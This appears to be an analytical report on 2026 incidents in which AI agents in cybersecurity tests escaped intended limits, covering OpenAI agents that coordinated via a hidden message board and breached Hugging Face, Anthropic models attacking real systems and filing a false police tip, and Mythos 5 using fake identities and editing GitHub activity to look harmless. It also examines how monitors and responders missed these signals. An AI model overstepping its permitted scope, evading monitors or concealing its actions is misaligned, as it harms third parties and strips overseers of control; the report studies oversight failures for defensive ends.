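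OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Many agents already had a way to produce the right flag but expected the scorer to also check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

### Warnings in May and June

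OpenAI's later investigation traced the behaviour back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote its own file to the internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, agents in training runs were using that service as a message board and as a route to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes this to mean that OpenAI "knew in late May". One team did, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled its security response in early July did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

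The delay mattered because the models were still being trained. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with each other, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents that built a new message board in July came from a model trained while the first board existed. Stopping the training in May might have prevented the model from learning this habit, which later repairs to the sandbox could not remove.

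On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious probing inside its research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision, which is probably the clearest missed opportunity in the case, because responders had correctly identified the source of the activity two weeks before the breach.

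OpenAI's report does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that hacking is expected during a hacking test, so an alert from one looks less alarming than the same alert from an office computer. But these agents were probing OpenAI's own network, which was not their assigned target. The investigation also seems to have ended too early. The previous evening, agents had gained administrator access to the package service and created accounts for themselves, and responders did not find any of this until 5 July.

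### An outage, a repair and a restart

The first strong response came after agents sent so much traffic to the package service that it stopped working late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and the responders who investigated found that someone had taken over the service at administrator level. They took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and on 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. The rebuild also erased the message board, although that was not its purpose.

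The security repair was quick and fairly thorough. It closed the known route and removed the access the agents had gained. But it did not address the agents' tendency to look for another route, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests with the same research model on 7 July. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI dates the first successful connection to the outside internet to about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

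That evening an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, and other agents found it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then bypassed them. Yet OpenAI's report mentions no alerts between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the entire attack on Hugging Face.

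### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, agents found valid Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. They first took confidential data from the company's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

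Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and it found the break-in through a combination of those signals. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams made contact.

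The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore noticed within 58 hours of the first data theft. That was slow compared with the agents, but much faster than OpenAI, whose next alert came more than eight days after that theft.

The attack was probably easier for Hugging Face to recognize than for OpenAI. Any outsider reading Hugging Face's production credentials is an intruder, whereas at OpenAI the same agents were taking a test that required them to hack something. Even so, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July, describes a weakness similar to OpenAI's. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority soon enough.

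The timing may have contributed, since two-thirds of the about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place on Saturday and Sunday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell at weekends, although it is unclear whether that affected its response.

The attack also weakened for a reason other than detection. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 the next day. The remaining agents still did serious damage, but Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack on Monday if the others had kept running.

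Hugging Face also had to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the attack commands it needed to analyse looked like an attack. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and did in hours what would normally take days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. Those were also in the logs, but people could not read them without further work.

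Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. In a later report, it confirmed that they had accessed five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

### How OpenAI made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The enquiry, which Willison (2026) treats with some amusement in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is good evidence that the people who sent it did not suspect their own agents.

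By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's research network. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym but not yet to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the actions behind this alert were separate from those that led to the breach. The tool had therefore caught a later episode of misbehaviour, and only the investigation that followed uncovered the earlier one.

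Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had regained access using material that earlier agents left behind. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one of the agents captured the flag for its task.

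The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked the company to cancel some of its credentials, which they had found among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the storage account that OpenAI had just identified. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an unnamed AI agent framework. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

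OpenAI's announcement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the activity on its own network, but the company needed information from Hugging Face to find out what else its agents had done. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape only over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. She writes that if OpenAI was fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly is in doubt. Later disclosures about May and June, however, showed that people at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity but either did not understand how serious it was or did not pass that on to those who could stop it.

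### Shutting down the models

Stopping the test was easier than stopping the research model, which existed in several versions used for different work. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access.

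The next day, nine days after linking its agents to the breach, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. There is no indication that the overlooked version was doing harm, but a developer can't pause every copy of a model without knowing where they all are.

OpenAI also rebuilt the affected cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, stayed available to the public with the safeguards that the tests had left out.

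### Where the four steps failed

Set against the four steps from attempt to interruption, OpenAI's record looks like this:

| Visible sign | Recognition | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, late May | An internal team saw both | OpenAI reports no decision to halt | Training continued |
| Probing of the network, 27 June | Responders traced it to agents in a test | Staff advised that the run could continue | Agents kept control of the package service |
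| Outage, 4–5 July | Responders found the takeover, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Repair the service and resume testing | Agents were back online within hours of the restart |
| New board, internet access and attack, 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | None | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| Unusual use of credentials, 19 July | A security tool raised an alert and responders linked it to the test | Stop the test | Shutdown began after five and a half hours |

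OpenAI could see most of what the agents did, because their transcripts recorded it and they wrote thousands of messages on a service that OpenAI hosted. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, points out that the models had probed their surroundings and communicated more and more often during training, and that this "was not that hidden".

Even random checks of transcripts might have caught the July activity. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the total was 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of theirs. Six hours after the first message, only 76 agents had posted, so a sample of the same size would have had about a 22% chance of including one. Many of the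 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so nobody could have read 100 of them in time without help from software.

OpenAI could also have focused on the 198 tasks that no model had solved. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join. Neither pattern was obvious beforehand, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI knew which ones its models had never solved.

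Recognition failed most clearly between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' chains of thought in many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. This left out some of the riskiest runs, in which capable models practised hacking with reduced safeguards.

Earlier, people had partly recognised the problem, and the larger failure was in deciding what to do about it. Each group had a reasonable task. The team in May was studying a model, the on-call staff in June were handling a security alert, and the responders in July were repairing a broken service. OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. Nobody was responsible for putting the three observations together and asking whether the model should run again. OpenAI's new alert procedures try to assign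 that responsibility in advance.

Staff probably found the outage easier to act on because it had already stopped a service that other researchers depended on. The activity of 27 June had not yet broken anything, and ending the run would have meant losing results. If this explains the difference, more alerts alone will not help much, since staff would still have to be willing to lose results before anything visibly went wrong.

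### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it deployed after the incident would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team "more than a day" before the breach. If the breach began with the first theft of data on 11 July, the alert would have come by the early hours of 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for about two days but had not yet found the Hugging Face credentials. A decisive response at that point could have prevented the attack.

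There is good reason to find the claim plausible. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some recognised that it was wrong. One agent refused to join and called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". The agents often knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, unlike the Anthropic model that thought it was in a simulation.

False alarms are also less of a problem when many agents are involved than when there is a single rare attempt. Suppose again that there were 30,000 agents, and that a monitor had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Six hours after the first message, it would have flagged about 68 of the 76 agents that had posted, along with about 300 harmless ones. Nearly one alarm in five would have been real, and the real ones would all have involved the same message board. A responder could have found the pattern by checking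 a few dozen alarms.

The weakness of the claim is that OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. It used the findings of its investigation to improve its monitors' ability to detect "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident", then reran them on old transcripts. A monitor tuned in this way should do well on the same incident. The result shows that the chains of thought contained enough evidence for software to find. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would have caught the activity if its designers had never heard of it, or that it would catch a different kind of escape.

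OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate for the rerun either. The 1% in the example may be too low for a hacking test, where ordinary work includes writing attacks and looking for weaknesses. OpenAI also says the classifiers it uses in its public products would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But those classifiers exist to block dangerous hacking, so they would presumably also flag an agent that was doing exactly what the test asked.

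A second result, from OpenAI's "auto-review" system, is more informative. Auto-review has another model check actions that require extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the transcripts tested. Since auto-review can block an action as well as report it, it could have helped even if nobody had answered an alert. But these were also transcripts of a known incident, and the agents might have behaved differently if auto-review had blocked their actions.

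No outsider has confirmed the claim about advance warning. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Even if the monitor had worked as OpenAI says, it would only have alerted staff, and the alert of 27 June did not lead them to stop the run. OpenAI could test the monitor and the staff together by planting simulated escapes that the monitor's designers have not seen, then measuring the time until the run stops.

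## Searching old records: what look-back reviews found

A look-back search covers transcripts in which nobody has yet noticed anything wrong, whereas OpenAI reran its improved monitor on transcripts of an incident it already understood. Live oversight missed every incident that a look-back search finds, so these searches are the most direct public evidence of how often live oversight fails. But a search can miss incidents too, and its detection rate is usually unknown, so the number it finds is only a minimum.

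### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it was supposed to be offline. It began on Thursday 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and started contacting the affected organisations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

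The incidents came from six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
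- In one run, an internal research model lost access to its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may have had several chances to notice such activity, because the model found user accounts in the company's database that Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left there earlier.

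PyPI came closest to catching an incident as it happened. Its security systems automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour. The removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic, which learned what its model had done only from its own transcripts.

Once Anthropic looked for the incidents, it found them in a day, so the evidence was easy to read, but it appeared in only six runs. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Sampling would have worked much better at OpenAI, where more than a thousand agents were involved.

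### The fourth incident and the wider search

The July search was meant to cover every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it used AI agents to search them, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. One of the runs in it, which used an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, turned out to be a fourth incident.

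The January run should have been easy to notice. Claude had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. Claude tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. An alert for failed attempts to end a run could have prompted someone to look at it.

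The mistake in July was in choosing which transcripts to search, so reading the chosen ones more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic widened the search in two steps. On 31 August it reported on a search of recent internal evaluations, in hacking and other subjects. It had found no case of a model breaking out through a flaw in the company's sandbox software, but it had found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, without compromising any outside system.

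The second step covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. They included training tasks, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

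People could not have done the second stage themselves, because reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The four incidents involved seven runs, fewer than one per million transcripts Claude reviewed. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem human reviewers face.

### A connection that nobody knew was open

All four incidents had the same immediate cause. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left access open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it until the July review.

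A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* says that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. That is accurate about the sandbox, since the models had no barrier to break through. The lack of a barrier also helps explain why nobody received an alert. A network block can record each attempt to cross it, but no block was in place. The people responsible thought there was one, so they had little reason to watch for connections it would have stopped.

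Checking for the error would have been fairly simple. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet before an evaluation and watching the logs during it. The models' connections left visible signs in all four incidents, so the first of the four steps from attempt to interruption succeeded, but the second failed because nobody was looking.

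The false statement in the prompt probably also made the models behave worse. A model that is told it is offline and then finds a working website can conclude either that the statement was wrong or that the website is fake. Mythos 5 and the research model mostly concluded that the website was fake. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the settings are wrong.

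### From operational error to faults in reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything was part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

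A month later, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. It wrote that the models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July account of what the models had believed. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

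The fourth incident had little to do with this change, which came mostly from experiments on the transcripts of the first three. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of it, and observed what it did next. For Mythos 5, the most worrying case, they found that:

- When new copies of the model saw each piece of evidence separately, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.
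- Stronger evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but no less likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read. If the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time.

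Replays also made the research model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A small chance of stopping at each point could still make a stop likely over a long run, unless a model that has decided to continue once tends to keep doing so. Anthropic does not know whether it does.

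Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was permitted. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not allowed. The September description of this incident also includes a deleted user account, which the July report did not mention.

These results are good evidence that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing, but much weaker evidence that a model knew its targets were real and pretended otherwise. Anthropic looked for signs of such pretence in the models' internal activity and found only faint ones, which it does not treat as decisive. The experiments used AI models to classify thousands of responses, and the researchers could not check every classification by hand, so comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40%, are more reliable than any single percentage.

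Anthropic found that its training of Mythos 5 was a likely contributor to the incidents. It had tested a version of the model trained on extra tasks that rewarded accepting failure instead of getting round an obstacle. It chose a version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. Its newer models did better in a simulation of the incidents but still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

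The September findings mean that operators cannot count on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise, or to describe its situation accurately in the transcript. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but closing the connection does not solve most of the problem, as it would have if July's view had been right.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

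On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from internal use as well as evaluations. Claude had submitted forms, got round payment restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and evaded limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

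The case that attracted the most attention happened on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form and indicated it might know something about one of the murders.

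The website marked the message as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the message in the site's records. By then 81 days had passed, including both the time before Anthropic noticed the tip and the time it took to report it.

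The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reports their complaint that nobody told them for months. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

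The tip did little practical harm, but a monitor looking for hacking would have found nothing unusual about it. Claude had permission to visit the page and carry out a task there, and people often fill in forms on websites. To catch the problem, the monitor would have had to recognise that this form asked for evidence in a murder case and that Claude had none.

Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

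### How the UK institute noticed its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found out about its incident much sooner, through a live security alert. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a human attacker could do.

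On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

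Over the following hours and days, staff carried out their own look-back search of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over ten runs between 25 and 28 July. The alert had led them to only one of those runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 used several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, Claude did not try to hide what it had done. Anyone who saw only the GitHub pages afterwards would have been misled, but AISI still had the agent's transcript.

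AISI detected the incident quickly, but partly by luck. General monitoring of its computers, which was not designed to judge what an agent was doing, flagged an unusual kind of traffic on the third day after the behaviour began. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

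As with the PyPI package and the Philadelphia tip, other people's ordinary precautions limited the damage. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes several cases as close calls because avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

| Event | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
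| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August, in Anthropic's search | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July, in Anthropic's search | 12 to 16 weeks |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October | 81 days |
| Unauthorised actions in the UK test | From 25 July 2026 | 28 July, after a security alert | 3 days |

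The delays were long mostly because nobody decided to search sooner. If a company searched its records every month and the search worked perfectly, the average delay would be about two weeks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. To interrupt them, a company would have to search several times a day, which would be close to live monitoring.

AISI later recreated the test in simulation to examine why Mythos 5 had behaved this way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. These findings,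 from a different test with a different setup, support Anthropic's September view.

### What a search can miss

A search can cover only what somebody recorded and kept. Even a perfect reader would miss runs that left no transcript and actions that a transcript omitted. Transcripts can also contain false entries, as in the OpenAI case. Records from outside the sandbox, such as network logs, can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have checked their records of this kind more thoroughly.

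The result also depends on what the searchers count as an incident. In September, Anthropic said it had found nothing else of similar severity. That didn't rule out many milder cases, and a month later it disclosed several. The Philadelphia tip came before the search of 481 million transcripts.

Filtering creates another gap, because nearly 472 million transcripts went no further than the first scan, which looked for signs of internet access. Looking for those signs made sense after four incidents that all involved the internet, but it was less suited to finding misconduct inside a company's own network, such as the takeover of OpenAI's package service.

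Even when the right transcript reaches the second stage, the model reading it may accept the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested this with the monitor that had missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when the transcript included the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

The monitor caught the other incident only when the agent's reasoning was left out, but leaving it out is not a general solution. It caught the research model's incident only because that model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had attacked a real company. From the actions alone, the monitor could not tell that anyone had been harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

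Comparing the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many incidents they missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in the next catch are already marked. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its September search found those three and one more. If the searches were independent, July's detection rate was about three in four, so the estimated total is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain unfound.

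With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The searches were also not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search, and both searches relied on AI models. Any kind of incident those models consistently misread would be missing from both counts.

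## Routine oversight inside AI companies

AI companies run standing systems that review what their models do, even when nothing has prompted a look-back search. Another AI model usually does the first review. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their systems publicly, and both changed them considerably in August 2026. Nearly all the figures on these systems come from the companies themselves, which decide what to measure and publish.

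### An ordinary day

The routine is similar at both companies. Software records what an agent does, including the reasoning it writes. An AI model reads the record and flags behaviour that looks wrong. People examine the most suspicious cases and can stop the run.

OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company uses it across its standard internal deployments. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review an agent's tool use and reasoning after each session. It looks for actions that don't fit what the user wanted or that break internal security and compliance rules.

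A machine reviews the interactions first because there are so many of them. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system has monitored tens of millions of interactions and flagged some that departed from users' intentions or broke policy. AINews also calls the monitoring "real-time", but the review comes about 30 minutes after a session ends. That is quick for a short session, but if an agent works for ten hours and does something wrong in the first hour, more than nine hours pass before anything reviews it.

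Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives a more detailed account, covering Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff were using heavily for coding and research. Automated monitors check most of this internal use after the fact. Other software filters out common types of false alarm and summarises the most worrying cases for researchers, who read a small number each week. Staff also find problems when they check the model's work, which they do often because they know its usual mistakes.

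When someone finds strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal messaging service, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a team to a major problem and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. Any company has to set priorities like this, but the early signs at OpenAI in May and June could easily have been put in the second group.

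Later filtering can discard a case that the first monitor caught, so the first monitor's results alone can overstate how well the whole system works. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later filtering focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them.

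### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff in 2026 because of what it found while monitoring the model's use. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened once employees began to use the model on a limited scale.

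This model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the result on GitHub.

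OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted when another company tested that model on the contest. This escape did no obvious damage, and the result was useful. But if the model that escaped had published a secret instead, closing the submission would also have come too late.

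In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them from the system that ran the test. When a security scanner blocked it, it got around the scanner. It described what it was doing both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. A person who approves commands one at a time has the same difficulty.

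OpenAI paused access and set about changing both the model and its supervision:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model further, partly because it had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, after which the user decides whether the work should continue.
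- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. Some of those ratings are debatable. In two cases, the model did no harm because its action failed. In one, it explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out.

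The pause is good evidence that monitoring can lead to action, but it is less useful for judging how quickly, because OpenAI gives no dates for the incidents or the pause. The new arrangement also lets the user, who most wants the work finished, overrule the monitor.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model's return. It published that statement on 20 July, the day it learned that agents in its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't contradict the statement, because the monitored model and the tests had different supervision, but it shows that a good record in one part of a company is weak evidence about another.

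The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and explaining why. He did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that will get around their restrictions whenever they can, because he expects them to get better at doing so. His objection holds only if monitors improve more slowly than the models they watch.

### Thirty minutes to rule out an alarm

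After the July incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and set time limits for the people who respond. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used to concentrate monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

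OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both time limits are met, the pause comes within about an hour of detection.

Most importantly, the August rule requires responders to stop a run unless they can show that the alert was harmless. On 27 June, responders knew where the alert came from, but under this rule that would not have been enough to let the run continue. People must still judge what counts as conclusive evidence, and a team that loses days of work with every pause has a reason to accept weak evidence.

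An hour is much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, when it took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. But it is still slow given how fast the agents worked at Hugging Face. A pause within an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage there, but not the first theft of data.

Paging implies that somebody is on call, but OpenAI does not say whether that is true day and night. This matters because all of its alerts around the July incident came at weekends. The next public test of the system also came at a weekend, on Sunday 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes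 later.

The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule gives staff to decide, before somebody stopped it by hand. The first two of the four steps from attempt to interruption had worked well, but the last had not. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the software had already stopped the run, as Uber's engineers assumed that a driver was watching the road, but OpenAI's public timeline does not show whether this happened.

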